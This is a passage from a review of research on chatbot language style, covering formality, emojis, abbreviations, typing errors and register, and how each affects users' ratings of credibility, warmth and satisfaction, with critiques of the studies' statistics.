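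American readers rated the information quality of the replies lower when they contained emojis. This is a real loss, because the comparison was with plain text, not an especially official style. The result is also closer to a measure of credibility than most in this field, since readers were judging the information itself. When the person in the transcript had shared painful feelings, emojis also made Americans less likely to say they would use the service.

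Petrova does not report how large these effects were, so the loss could be too small to matter. The participants were also reading about someone else's distress, and a person who had just described their own might welcome a sympathetic emoji or resent it more. Longer conversations improved Americans' ratings on every measure, including information quality. A designer worried about credibility might therefore gain more by making the bot handle follow-up questions well than by removing its emojis.

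Chinese readers' ratings did not change with the use of emojis, but many of them were already at the top of the scale. Someone who gives the plain version 7 out of 7 and likes the emoji version even better can only give it 7 again, and a slight dislike may not lower the rating to 6. Chinese readers may be indifferent to emojis in this setting, or the questionnaire may not have captured their preferences.

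ChatGPT gave longer and more detailed answers in Chinese than in English, so the researchers had it translate the English answers into Chinese, and three bilingual speakers checked the translations. This kept the two sets of transcripts comparable, but it meant that Chinese participants were judging replies written for English speakers, including any emojis chosen to suit an English conversation.

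### Whether an official tone adds authority

If informal language reduces a chatbot's authority, people might be more willing to follow its advice when it uses formal language. *Enhancing AI Conversational Agents for Effective Advice-Giving*, a doctoral thesis by Hashemi (2025), tested this with 452 native English speakers in the United States or the United Kingdom. Participants imagined asking a chatbot for advice on either a travel destination or online security, and saw the conversation on screen instead of talking to a live bot. The chatbot used either formal or informal wording, following the distinction set out by Liebrecht and colleagues, and its avatar wore either a suit and tie or a hoodie.

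Formal language increased people's intention to follow the advice by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, a modest but useful effect that explained about 4% of the variation in their answers. The suit and tie made no difference, and the effect of language did not differ reliably between travel and online security.

Hashemi explains the effect with politeness theory, in which positive politeness shows liking and closeness, while negative politeness keeps a respectful distance and avoids imposing. Formal language should convey more negative politeness. This should reduce reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be limiting their freedom to choose, and so make them more willing to take the advice. Unlike "Get a password manager, trust me!!", the question "Would you like to consider a password manager?" leaves the decision to the user.

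The thesis reports these links:

| Link | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Formal language → negative politeness | +0.262 |
| Negative politeness → reactance | −0.577 |
| Reactance → intention to follow advice | −0.577 |
| Formal language → positive politeness | −0.242 |
| Positive politeness → reactance | +0.104 |

Multiplying the first three coefficients gives the indirect effect through negative politeness: 0.262 × −0.577 × −0.577 ≈ +0.09. The route through positive politeness adds only about 0.01. Together, the two routes account for at most a quarter of the total effect of formal language, so most of the benefit came from something else.

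Even that share is uncertain, because the second and third coefficients and their confidence intervals are identical to three decimal places, probably through a copying error. The thesis also lists its hypothesis that positive politeness reduces reactance as "supported", although the coefficient shows a slight increase. If that sign is right, a friendly, familiar manner made people a little more resistant to the bot's advice.

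Hashemi suggests that users also found formal language authoritative and credible. This could explain the missing three quarters, but the questionnaire did not measure credibility. People may just as well have followed the formal advice because it was easier to take seriously, or because the informal version irritated them.

It isn't clear that formal language made people more likely to take the advice. Participants rated the informality of the wording at 5.67 for the informal version and 3.84 for the formal one, which is close to the middle of the seven-point scale. As in the furniture-shop experiment, they saw the "formal" bot as fairly neutral. The difference in advice-taking could therefore have arisen because slang and emojis put people off. Separating the two effects would require an experiment with informal, neutral and distinctly formal versions of the same advice.

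A second experiment in the thesis tested directness, another feature of an official manner. People imagined asking a chatbot whether a season was a good time to visit a destination, and it answered either directly or indirectly. Directness had no detectable effect on whether they intended to follow the advice. They were more inclined to follow it when it confirmed the choice they already had in mind.

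Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, tested an authoritative manner with a live language model. In the study, 360 people in the European Union and the United Kingdom talked for three minutes to a bot built on GPT-4o, which asked them to donate to a fictional wildlife charity. The researchers instructed half of the bots to be authoritative, which meant making statements, asking no questions and saying "we" instead of "I". They instructed the other half to be submissive, which meant being apologetic and hesitant and asking many questions. The bots were also either optimistic or pessimistic, and argued from either emotion or evidence.

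An authoritative manner did not detectably change trust in the bot, its perceived competence or the amount people donated. Participants rated submissive bots 0.21 points more benevolent, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. If this small difference is real, submissive bots seemed more benevolent without seeming less competent, which is inconsistent with the trade-off.

But many people may not have noticed the manipulation. In a separate check with 193 participants, only 59% correctly identified whether a bot was authoritative or submissive. For bots that were both optimistic and submissive, the figure was below 25%, probably because a cheerful bot sounds confident even when it hedges. Submissive bots said "I" and "me" more often than authoritative ones, but there was no reliable difference in their expressions of certainty. The experiment therefore shows that these particular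 instructions did not make the bot more credible, but it is weaker evidence about how credible a convincingly authoritative bot would be. Earlier studies that Genç and colleagues cite found that an assertive tone affects how many factual errors people think a language model's answers contain.

Authority is also different from formality. A speaker can be authoritative in casual language, as when a doctor says "You're fine, it's just a cold", or hesitant in formal language ("I regret that I may be mistaken"). The instructions to GPT-4o concerned confidence and status, and did not tell it to avoid contractions. The experiment therefore shows that a more commanding manner does not reliably add credibility, but it cannot show whether formal wording does.

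The type of argument had a clearer effect. Bots that used evidence scored 0.36 points higher for competence than bots that appealed to emotion, and their messages contained more numbers. The researchers had instructed the model to invent realistic data, so people were giving the bots credit for made-up statistics.

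## The view that language should fit the agent's role

Supporters of a third view argue that no wording is friendly or credible in itself, and that people react to whether it matches what they expect from someone in the agent's position. "No worries, we'll sort it!" is reassuring from a bicycle shop but worrying from a heart surgeon. By the same reasoning, a games company should lose goodwill if it writes as formally as a court. The other two views, that informality has no drawbacks and that it reduces authority, both assume that informal language has an effect of its own.

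The argument rests on role theory, which the psychologists Sarbin and Allen described in 1968. A role is a social position, such as doctor, customer or friend, that comes with expected behaviour. According to the theory, an encounter goes well when both sides behave as their roles require. Formal language keeps some distance between people, which they expect from strangers but not from friends. An informal message from a stranger therefore implies a closeness that does not exist.

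Fit with the agent's role could explain why experiments on informal language have produced conflicting results, since they put agents in different roles. But "fit" can easily become an empty explanation, because researchers can call any wording unsuitable once they know people disliked it. To test the view properly, researchers have to establish in advance which language suits a role, and then show that the same wording does well in one role and badly in another.

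### Messages from familiar and unfamiliar brands

*Don't pretend to be my friend!* (Gretry, Horváth and colleagues, 2017) came close to testing this view, but it compared informal and formal messages from brands on social media rather than from chatbots. Informal language increased people's trust in brands they knew and reduced their trust in brands they didn't know. People considered it appropriate from a familiar brand and inappropriate from an unfamiliar one. Role theory predicts this result if a familiar brand counts as an acquaintance and an unfamiliar one as a stranger.

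According to strategy+business' *140 Characters Can Make or Break Your Brand*, the work comprised three experiments with real and fictitious brands. The article describes the informal style as using first names, "awesome", exclamation marks and emojis, and the formal style as using full sentences, proper punctuation and plenty of "please" and "thank you". If that description is accurate, the two styles also differed in personalisation and politeness. Someone who dislikes an unknown company using their first name may not mind its contractions. The outcome measured was trust in the brand, which could fall because the company seems pushy, even if no one thinks it less competent.

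Other research on brands gives the view mixed support. Many languages have a formal and an informal word for "you", such as *usted* and *tú* in Spanish. Leung, Lenoir and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer preference for formal address and informal address from warm brands*, found that a brand's personality affects which of the two consumers prefer. But a master's thesis on two familiar cosmetics brands, *The effect of informal vs. formal online-based interactive brand communication style*, found that matching the style to the brand's personality had no effect on trust. Trust was higher with informal messages than with formal ones, as Gretry and colleagues would predict for familiar brands. A master's thesis is weak evidence, but this one suggests that a style's fit with the brand's familiarity may matter even when its fit with the brand's personality does not.

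### Why the pattern has not appeared with chatbots

Liebrecht and colleagues designed their furniture-shop experiment partly to repeat this test with live bots. Participants were more familiar with one brand (5.89 out of 7) than with the other, a fictional shop (2.19), but the effect of informal language on appropriateness did not differ reliably between the two. The researchers concluded that customers apparently do not assign different roles to chatbots.

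The data are too imprecise for that conclusion. Informal language seemed to suit the familiar brand better, but the 0.47-point gap in appropriateness had an equally large standard error, so the true gap could plausibly be between about −0.5 and +1.4 points. With so few people using each version, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting the pattern only if the difference was 1.3 points or more, which is about how much individual participants typically differed. Even the informal bot's clear gain in social presence was smaller than that. Liebrecht and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate difference.

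Low statistical power is a less convincing explanation for the bot studies as a group. Liebrecht and van der Weegen's 2019 experiment with Booky and Bookbot did not find the pattern either. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), a near-replication of that experiment, again found no significant effect of brand familiarity. Both experiments changed much more than the informality of the language, which may have hidden an effect specific to informality. Still, three failures to find the pattern suggest that it is weaker with bots than with human messages, if it occurs with bots at all.

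The near-replication is also some evidence against the idea that customers in 2019 were too new to chatbots to have expectations, because its participants had presumably used chatbots much more. The customer's situation may matter more than their experience with chatbots. Gretry and colleagues studied what companies post on social media, while the chatbot users were placing or changing an order. Customers who start a conversation to get something done may not find a casual reply presumptuous.

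People may also judge a chatbot mainly by what they expect of chatbots in general. Someone who has used a dozen service bots knows roughly how they write, so a new one from an unknown shop would seem fairly familiar. The idea that language should fit a role could then still hold, but Gretry and colleagues' advice about familiar and unfamiliar brands would not carry over to chatbots.

### How register analysis measures the language of a role

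Role theory does not specify which words suit which role, but linguists can find out with register analysis. Douglas Biber and colleagues developed this method over about 40 years, and *It's How You Say It* (Chaves, Doerry and colleagues, 2019) applied it to chatbots for tourists.

The analyst first describes the situation in which people produced the text. A program then labels and counts the text's grammatical features, adjusting the counts for length so that one contraction in a 20-word answer counts as 50 per 1,000 words. Finally, the analyst relates the counts to the situation. For example, a tourist office's messages may contain many nouns because visitors need the names of places, while friends say "I" and "you" more because they often talk about themselves.

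Biber groups linguistic features that tend to occur together into dimensions. One dimension runs from informational text, which is dense with nouns and prepositions, to "involved" text, which resembles speech and has more pronouns, contractions and present-tense verbs. A separate dimension measures formality, meaning how technical and abstract the language is. One text can therefore be both more like speech and more formal than another, which is impossible on a single scale from formal to informal.

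### The tourist-assistant experiment

Chaves and colleagues used this method to test whether people prefer the language that professionals use in a role. In summer 2018, they hired three experienced staff members from the visitor center in Flagstaff, Arizona, to answer questions over Facebook Messenger without a script. About 30 tourists took part, and a researcher added questions from websites such as TripAdvisor. This produced about 540 question-answer pairs.

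For a contrasting register, the researchers took 999 tourism conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of dialogues from websites for people learning English. These conversations imitate face-to-face service, such as checking in at a hotel. The researchers then used a script to replace words and phrases in the staff's answers until the features were about as frequent as in DailyDialog. For example, "There are always a lot of great options in downtown Flagstaff" became "We always have places you can visit".

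| Feature, per 1,000 words | Staff's answers | DailyDialog | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 2–12 | 27 | 22–31 |
| First-person pronouns ("I", "we") | 11–18 | 55 | 38–42 |
| Second-person pronouns ("you") | 23–45 | 82 | 59–69 |
| Nouns | 278–328 | 226 | 258–281 |
| Adjectives before a noun | 44–55 | 20 | 23–27 |
| Linking words such as "however" | 0.7–2.5 | 5.2 | 3.1–4.6 |

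(The ranges cover the three members of staff. The paper describes these figures as counts per 10,000 words, but nouns would then make up only 2% or 3% of the text.)

In March 2020, 178 people in the United States compared the two versions. They saw one tourist's question at a time with both answers, which they believed came from a chatbot, but did not talk to a live agent. Each person made 27 choices, nine each on which answer was more appropriate, which was more credible, and which gave the better experience. After the researchers removed blanks and "I don't know" responses, 4,718 of the 4,806 choices remained. People mostly chose the staff's original answers but preferred the rewritten version for a few questions.

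Chaves and colleagues had predicted this result. They based their idea of suitable language on what professionals wrote, not on what the participants liked, so their version of the view is not circular.

The result does not favour either formal or informal language. The rewritten answers had more contractions and pronouns, which are casual, but also more linking words such as "however" and "therefore", which are formal. DailyDialog was much more like speech than the staff's answers and also slightly more formal, though the difference in formality was not statistically significant. Either the contractions or the linking words could explain the result, so it fits both the view that informal language reduces credibility and the view that it is harmless.

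### Whether people disliked the register or the rewriting

To check whether the rewriting had simply made the answers worse, the researchers had 88 other people judge 54 randomly chosen pairs. The judges rated the information in the two versions as very similar (87 on a scale from 0 to 100). They found the rewritten answers a little less natural and less well written, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.10).

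But the main experiment used the 54 pairs that the rewriting had changed most, rather than a random sample, and these were the most likely to have lost information or become awkward. One staff member wrote, "There are $2 off coupons inside the visitor center behind the desk." The rewritten version was "The visitor center has $2 off coupons you can get", which omits that the coupons are behind the desk. People may find a more specific answer more credible whatever its register.

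Chaves and Gerosa repeated the experiment in *The impact of chatbot linguistic register on user perceptions* (2021; final version 2022), this time rewriting the staff's answers to resemble Frames, a collection of 1,349 text conversations about booking travel packages. Frames is closer to the staff's situation than DailyDialog because it also consists of instant messages between travellers and assistants. In September 2020, 145 new participants made 3,915 choices and again mostly preferred the original answers.

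The replication shows that the result does not depend on DailyDialog, but it does not rule out the possibility that the rewriting itself made the answers worse. Chaves and Gerosa used the same rewriting method and again selected the most heavily changed answers. The originals did better in both experiments, although the rewritten versions had more contractions than the originals in the first experiment and fewer in the replication. This could be because the professionals had found the right register for their role, or because people prefer answers that have not been edited by search and replace. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask other professionals to write new answers in a different register.

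Both experiments also kept the agent in a single role. If people prefer language that fits the role, they should prefer the rewritten style in some other role. Many DailyDialog conversations involve hotel staff, so people might prefer that style from a bot that checks in hotel guests. Without evidence of such a reversal, the results don't show that people's preference for one set of answers depended on the role.

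Some earlier chatbot research, which Chaves and colleagues cite, suggests that unsuitable language does little harm. Balaji argued that users hardly care about style as long as they understand the answer, and that a chatbot's language need only be mildly appropriate. Elsholz and colleagues found that people thought a bot using modern English was easier to use than one using Shakespearean English, but less fun. Few roles call for Shakespearean English, so people don't always penalise unexpected language, at least when judging how enjoyable a bot is.

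### Whether language predicted people's choices

Chaves and colleagues also built a statistical model to find out which features influenced the choices. For each feature, they subtracted its count in the rewritten answer from its count in the original. The model multiplied each difference by a coefficient and added the results:

score = constant + coefficient × (original count − rewritten count) + the same for every other feature

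A positive score predicts that the person will choose the rewritten answer, and a negative score predicts the original. The method sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. It left nonzero coefficients for many linguistic features, but not for who was choosing, how much that person liked human-like conversation with chatbots, or which staff member had written the original. Chaves and colleagues concluded that register matters more than individual preferences.

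The model gives this conclusion little support. It was only slightly more accurate than always predicting that people would pick the original answer. It was better at ranking choices by how likely people were to pick the rewritten answer, but the researchers tested it on choices within the same 54 pairs of answers it had learned from. A model can do fairly well on such a test by learning which pairs had a poor rewritten version, whatever made it poor, so the result does not show that it could predict choices between new answers.

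The comparison with personal traits is also weaker than it looks. The model could measure whether a person generally preferred the originals, but not whether one person liked contractions while another disliked them. It also used only nine choices per person for each quality, which is little evidence of individual taste. The experiment therefore does not establish how much users differ in the language they prefer.

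### Which features people preferred

The paper's conclusions about individual features have a more basic problem. Chaves and colleagues took a negative coefficient to mean that people wanted more of a feature if the rewriting had removed it, but less of a feature if the rewriting had added it. These interpretations cannot both be right, because a coefficient on the difference between the two versions' counts means the same thing whichever count is higher.

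Chaves and colleagues reported that people preferred fewer contractions, but by their own formula people preferred more. The rewriting had added contractions, so suppose an original answer has none and its 20-word rewritten version has one, or 50 per 1,000 words. Subtracting the rewritten version's rate from the original's gives 0 − 50 = −50. Multiplying that by the coefficient for credibility, −0.008, gives +0.4, which makes the model more likely to predict that people will choose the answer with the contraction.

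The replication supports this correction. The originals had more contractions there, so the mistake does not arise. People preferred answers with more contractions for both appropriateness and experience. Chaves and Gerosa thought this contradicted the first experiment, and suggested that people had disliked the contractions in that experiment because many occurred in phrases like "I'd", which made the bot seem too human. Once the sign is corrected, the two experiments agree, so this explanation is unnecessary.

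| Feature | Preference in the first experiment | Preference in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | more (corrected) | more |
| Third-person pronouns ("they") | fewer | fewer |
| Clauses with "if" (credibility only) | fewer | fewer |
| Nouns | fewer | more |
| Adjectives before a noun | more | fewer |

The researchers suggest that a bot that uses "if" to list options ("if you like hiking...") sounds unsure of its information. This may be useful to designers, but the effect was tiny, and in the replication it was no larger than its variation between runs of the model. The preferences for nouns and adjectives reversed between the experiments, although both used the same staff's answers and the signs of these coefficients need no correction. This is a good reason not to base a style guide on any of the coefficients.

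For other features that the first rewriting added, such as "I", "you" and "however", even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The same correction would reverse the paper's conclusions about these features, but the replication has no coefficients for first- or second-person pronouns, and its coefficient for linking words like "however" is indistinguishable from noise.

Twelve people did the first experiment in a laboratory and explained their choices, but their explanations do not show which reading is right either. Several disliked "I guess" and "I believe", which fits the corrected reading, while others disliked "however" and "you", which fits the original one.

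Their comments are more useful for distinguishing "I" from "we", which the model counted as the same feature. One person felt that a bot's "I" was the developer's attempt to trick people into thinking it had opinions. Another found "We have 50 miles of trails" more personable than "There are 50 miles of trails". Chaves and colleagues suggest that "we" works because it presents the bot as a representative of the visitor center, a role a machine can fill without pretending to be a person.

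## Which informal features matter: emojis, abbreviations and word choice

The three views differ on informal language as a whole, but most of the experiments behind them changed several features at once. Emma had a woman's name as well as casual wording, the informal furniture bot combined eight features, and the rewritten tourist answers had both more contractions and more words like "however". Suppose emojis make a bot seem half a point friendlier and abbreviations make it seem half a point colder. An experiment that adds both will find no effect because the two cancel out. Researchers who combined different features could therefore get different results without making a mistake.

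Tests of single features used to be very rare. *Techniques for Improving Communication of Emotional Content in Text-Only Web-Based Therapeutic Communications*, a 2017 review, screened 5,731 publications and found only six that tested the effect of a particular technique, all of them on smileys or emoticons. Researchers have since tested other features, but often in messages between people, so applying the results to bots takes some guesswork.

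### Casual wording and inviting phrases

Van Hooijdonk and Liebrecht (2021) tried to separate casual wording from friendly content in *Chatbots in the tourism industry*. Dutch participants booked flights and hotels by talking to live, scripted bots for either the well-known travel company TUI or the fictional FlexFlight. In the first experiment, with 98 people, the bot used either formal or informal language. In the second, with 101 people, some bots used "invitational rhetoric", phrases that draw the customer into a conversation, such as jokes, sympathy, apologies and good wishes. These bots wrote "Have a nice trip!" where the others wrote "The booking is completed".

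| Change to the bot | Brand | Effect on social presence | Indirect effect on attitude to the brand | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal language | Unfamiliar | +1.89 | +0.90 | +0.29 | +1.19 |
| Informal language | Familiar | +1.24 | +0.59 | +0.28 | +0.87 |
| Inviting phrases | Unfamiliar | +1.01 | +0.44 | −0.32 | +0.12 |
| Inviting phrases | Familiar | +2.38 | +1.04 | −0.21 | +0.83 |

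(All scales have seven points. The effects for the familiar brand and the totals follow from the published coefficients.)

Informal language and inviting phrases both made the bots feel more human, and 25 inviting phrases increased social presence about as much as 133 informal changes. For the unfamiliar brand, though, informal language improved attitudes by more than a point, while inviting phrases barely changed them. Van Hooijdonk and Liebrecht suggest that people find jokes and sympathy inappropriate from a company they don't know. Role theory predicts this, but here it applies to friendly content and not to casual wording. However, Liebrecht and van der Weegen did not find this pattern with Booky, which also used inviting phrases.

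The separation was incomplete because the inviting bot also used emoticons to mark its jokes. The two experiments also had different participants and used slightly different scales to measure attitude to the brand. The scales covered whether the brand was friendly, empathetic and respectful, but not whether it was expert or honest. The results therefore provide good evidence about friendliness but almost none about credibility.

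The informal bot combined six features. Of its 133 changes, 44 put a sentence in the active voice and 45 replaced the formal Dutch word for "you" with the informal one. Only the other 44 were emoticons, capitals, extra punctuation or sounds such as "woohoo". English has a single "you", so an English-speaking bot could not reproduce the pronoun changes, which were about a third of the total.

None of the changes to the tourism bot's language was an abbreviation. The furniture bot's informal version did use abbreviations, and it improved attitudes to the brand by only 0.13 points in total. Abbreviations may partly explain the small improvement, but people also saw a bigger difference in informality between the tourism bots (6.06 against 3.89) than between the furniture bots.

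### Abbreviations and perceived effort

Abbreviations seem to do harm in messages between people. The evidence comes from eight preregistered studies with 5,306 participants, which Fang, Zhang and Maglio published in full as *Shortcuts to Insincerity* and summarised in *How the use of texting abbreviations affects impression management* (2024). They began with two competing predictions. Abbreviations might seem casual and make people feel closer, or they might look like a lack of effort and make the sender seem less sincere.

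In the largest rating study described in *Texting abbreviations come with a hidden social penalty* (Petrova, 2025), 1,170 people read text conversations on 12 topics, from sports to politics. They rated senders who spelled words out about half a point more sincere than senders who abbreviated, and rated their own likelihood of replying about half a point higher. In two more rating studies, abbreviations lowered ratings even when they made up just 10% of the words, and even when readers imagined that the sender was a close friend. In a separate study, people wrote shorter replies to abbreviated messages.

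The researchers then looked at behaviour:

- On the messaging platform Discord, they asked 1,889 members of an anime channel to recommend a show. Fewer people answered the abbreviated messages, although the published coefficient of 0.02 suggests a gap of only about two percentage points.
- In five-minute text-based speed dates with 196 people, one person in each pair had to use eight set terms, either in full or abbreviated. Partners found the abbreviators less sincere. They were also less willing to share contact details, but Young (2025), in *‘omg rly’*, notes that this difference was only marginally significant.
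- In more than 200,000 Tinder conversations, each extra percentage point of abbreviations went with conversations about 7% shorter, according to the University of Toronto's *R u there?* (2024). This is only a correlation, since people who are less interested in a match may abbreviate more.

Most participants did not expect this. When asked, 80% predicted that recipients would be indifferent to abbreviations, and only 15.8% predicted a negative reaction.

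The results favour the effort account. Readers thought that abbreviators had put less effort into the conversation, and this perception statistically explained the lower sincerity ratings. As with social presence, nobody randomly assigned people to perceive more or less effort, so the explanation is less certain than the effect. *Sorries seem to have the harder words* (2025) provides some independent support. People ranked apologies with longer words as more apologetic than apologies with nearly the same meaning in shorter words. Rare words made no difference, which suggests that readers respond to the effort of producing the message rather than to impressive vocabulary.

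It is unclear whether the account applies to bots. A program needs no more effort to write "as soon as possible" than "ASAP", so users who think about this should not mind the short form. But in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), 196 participants rated AI replies as more effortful than human replies, and the more effortful a reply seemed, the more empathic they found it. If people judge effort from the text alone, abbreviations could make a bot seem careless too. There seems to be no published experiment that changes only the abbreviations in a chatbot's messages, so this remains a guess.

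These studies also used much heavier abbreviation than a company is likely to use. In one Discord message, nine of the 42 words were abbreviated, including "hav", "tryin", "bout" and "memb" (for "member"). Some of these look more like spelling mistakes than like "ASAP". Fang and colleagues also use "contraction" for forms such as "rlly" and "wud". They did not test ordinary contractions, and even the full-text version of the Discord message contained "I'm" and "What's", so this research gives designers no reason to remove "it'll".

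Sincerity is close to honesty, which is one part of credibility, so abbreviations may lower that part first. However, Fang warns that some participants may have treated the sincerity question as a general "good or bad" rating. The studies do not show whether abbreviations make a sender seem less expert.

### Which emojis, and how many

Unlike abbreviations, emojis add something to a message. Huh (2025), in *The impact of emojis on perceived responsiveness and relationship satisfaction*, showed 260 people text conversations and asked them to imagine that the replies came from friends. They found replies with emojis more responsive than replies in plain text. If readers take an emoji as a sign of extra care and an abbreviation as a sign of less care, the two effects could cancel out when a bot uses both.

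Facial emojis show an expression, while non-facial ones show objects, animals, symbols or gestures. Non-facial emojis make up about 80% of those in Unicode, the standard character set for computers. Facial emojis are better at expressing emotion, according to *A Systematic Review of Emoji*, from 2019. That may be a drawback for a bot, since users may doubt that a machine has the feeling a smiling face implies, whereas an aeroplane emoji only illustrates a flight.

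Pescatore and Farace (2025), in *The effect of non-facial emojis-text congruency on user satisfaction in chatbot interactions*, tested whether a non-facial emoji has to match the text. A flower suits a gardening assistant's greeting, for example, but a flame does not. Participants went through a simulated chat, choosing their replies from set options, and saw matching emojis, mismatched emojis or none. The researchers had described three smaller or earlier tests in *The Influence of Congruent Emojis on Chatbot Perceived Competence and Customer Satisfaction*, including the main travel experiment. The table gives average satisfaction out of 7:

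| Test | Matching emojis | Text only | Mismatched emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel pilot (86 people) | 5.38 | 4.83 | 4.58 |
| Travel pilot, after a service failure (90 people) | 4.80 | 4.34 | 4.18 |
| Main travel experiment (278 people) | 5.75 | 4.58 | 3.34 |
| Healthcare experiment (347 people, including a fourth version) | 4.54 | 4.15 | 4.04 |

In the main travel experiment, matching emojis also raised perceived competence from 4.70 to 5.76, while mismatched ones lowered it to 3.22. Pescatore and Farace argue that people expect machines to be consistent, so a mismatched emoji looks like a fault in the program. These effects are very large for such a small change and are probably exaggerated. In the first pilot, which used the same materials, the gap between matching and mismatched emojis was a third as large.

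The effects were smaller in the healthcare experiment, possibly because the mismatch was milder. Matching emojis made the bot seem more competent than mismatched ones did (4.33 against 3.77), but not detectably more competent than plain text did. The researchers concluded that matching emojis do not help after a service failure, but the gap in the service-failure pilot was 0.62 points, close to the 0.80 in the other pilot. With 90 people, the pilot was too small to show that the effect had disappeared.

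It is also unclear why a matching emoji would make a bot seem competent. Pescatore and Farace think it makes the message clearer. But in work on human senders summarised in *Mad or mad-mad*, Hand and colleagues found that people rated text-only messages as clearer than messages with any kind of emoji. Both object emojis and positive faces made senders seem warmer. The Bologna experiments used no facial emojis, so they cannot show that a bot should avoid them. *Are emojis better?* (2025) cites a study in which humorous emojis made people more willing to use a chatbot again after a service failure, partly because the bot seemed more intelligent.

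The healthcare experiment had a fourth version that is particularly useful here, because it kept the matching emojis and made the wording informal. Satisfaction fell from 4.54 to 3.89, while perceived competence did not change detectably. Casual words therefore put some people off even when the emojis stayed the same. The researchers describe the wording as excessively informal, so milder wording might do less harm. (The pretest averages for formal and informal text are the wrong way round for the scale as printed, presumably a labelling error.)

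The number of informal elements matters too, at least in advertising. Rapezzi (2024), in *Brand Language in the Social Media Marketplace*, studied "internet slang", which she defines to include emojis, abbreviations and catchphrases. Across more than 18,000 posts by 26 large brands, engagement rose with the first few elements and then fell, peaking at about three in a 38-word post. In an experiment, 447 people read a fictional soda brand's post with zero, three or six elements. Their average ratings of the post were 4.51, 4.93 and 4.51 out of 7, respectively. Six elements made the post seem more playful than three did, but also made the brand seem more manipulative, insincere and pushy.

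In a follow-up with 145 people, perceived competence was 4.68 with three informal elements and 4.39 with six. Rapezzi treats this as no difference, but with so small a sample, a drop of more than half a point is still possible. The drop in perceived honesty is clearer, which suggests that brands that overuse casual language may seem to be trying too hard before they seem incompetent. Service bots may have more leeway, because the decline was weaker when a post was not promotional and when people trusted the brand.

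### Exclamation marks, interjections and typing errors

Nautilus' *Your Exclamation Points Speak Volumes* reports that exclamation marks made human senders seem warmer but less powerful and less analytical. SocPortal's *Study*, which covers the same research, reports that perceived competence did not fall. Evidently, a single competence score can miss a drop in how analytical someone seems.

The broadest evidence on a single verbal feature in bots comes from a thesis by Sheehan, who ran seven experiments on interjections such as "wow", "aww" and "hmm". Customers were more satisfied and more willing to buy when a human or chatbot agent used them. They felt that the agent was listening, in a good mood and human. But interjections also acknowledge what the customer has just said, so some of the benefit may come from that rather than from casual language.

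Capital letters have had less attention. In *I Believe in a Thing Called Bot*, Westerman, Cross and Lindmark (2018) separately varied capitalised words and typing errors in a "chatbot's" replies. A researcher secretly operated the chatbot. Typing errors made it seem less human, but they reported no such effect for capitals. *Beyond Words* (2025), which reviews this work, concludes that neither tends to improve how users see an agent.

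Some designers have added typing errors to make bots seem human, though such errors are not informal language as such. In *Is Making Mistakes Human?* (2021), Bührke, Brendel and colleagues had 228 people book an electric bike through a live German-language bot. Half of the bots were plain and half were humanlike, with a name, a greeting and emoticons. Some of each kind made errors such as "Heloo". Errors lowered social presence from 3.76 to 3.13 in the humanlike bots but made no reliable difference in the plain ones. Ratings of service quality fell by about 0.3 points on average, which was not quite statistically significant. In their comments, participants blamed the developers, and one called typing errors "a sign of unprofessionalism".

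A bot can avoid this by correcting itself. In *Imperfectly Human*, Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024) had 518 people talk to a live scripted agent that made no typos, left two uncorrected, or corrected them at once ("*help"). People rated how human the agent seemed at 3.45, 3.50 and 4.07 out of 7, respectively. In another experiment, people watched messages from an agent they knew to be a chatbot, and a corrected typo still raised the score from 2.53 to 3.25. Errors of this kind did not seem to affect judgements of general competence. But a program doesn't mistype by accident, so a bot that fakes typos misleads its users, and customers who found out might well think it less honest.

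### An experiment that would separate the features

A factorial experiment would show what each feature does. Researchers would choose features such as emojis, abbreviations, contractions and exclamation marks, and write a version of the bot for every combination. Four features that are each either present or absent give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions. The version with none of these features would write "It will leave the warehouse as soon as possible", and the version with all four would write "It'll leave the warehouse ASAP! 📦" The other 14 would use some of the features, including one that differs from the formal version only in its use of "ASAP".

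Every participant helps to test all four features, so a study with sixteen versions needs fewer people than one might expect. With 1,600 people, each version would have 100 users, but 800 people would see emojis and 800 would not, with the same split for the other three features. If individual ratings differ by about 1.3 points, as they did in the furniture-shop experiment, the study could estimate each feature's effect to within about 0.13 points either way. Four separate experiments with 400 people each would have twice that margin of error.

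Separate experiments would also miss interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, Bührke and colleagues found that typing errors harmed only the humanlike bot, and Heppner and colleagues found that one kind of cue could counteract another. The factorial design could estimate the interaction between any two features to within about 0.25 points. Testing all eight features of the furniture bot this way would take 256 versions, so researchers would probably have to start with the few features that designers use most.

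It would be hard to keep the content the same across versions. A fair test of "Awesome", for example, would need a formal counterpart that expresses as much pleasure, such as "We are delighted to confirm your order". A smiley also adds emotion, so the example above uses a parcel emoji instead. The questionnaire would also have to measure warmth, expertise and honesty separately, because an abbreviation might make a bot seem less sincere without making anyone doubt its information about the parcel's location.

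## How the subject and the stakes change the effect

The conflicting results would make sense if informal language reduced an agent's credibility only when the subject is serious. People may accept "no worries" from a parcel-tracking bot but doubt a bot that writes it while asking about chest pain. However, *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (Cox, 2024) cites one study in which people found an HIV advice bot too formal for a chat app, and another in which people found a financial-services bot too informal for its task. Both subjects are serious, so seriousness alone can't explain which tone people want.

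### Asking for a medical history

The thesis describes in full two experiments that Cox and Ooi first published in *Does Chatbot Language Formality Affect Users' Self-Disclosure?* (2022). In the first, 187 people in the United States looked at a screenshot of a chat in which a bot helped someone find life insurance. The bot used either casual or formal language, and ended by asking for the person's income, credit score or medical history. About 31 people saw each of the six versions. In an earlier survey, American consumers had considered income less sensitive than the other two.

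| Information requested | Competence, casual → formal | Appropriateness of tone, casual → formal | Likelihood of disclosing, casual → formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5.40 → 5.55 | 5.60 → 5.69 | 5.03 → 5.34 |
| Credit score | 5.47 → 5.18 | 5.53 → 5.23 | 4.41 → 4.35 |
| Medical history | 4.56 → 5.40 | 4.26 → 5.72 | 3.51 → 3.48 |

(All scales have seven points.)

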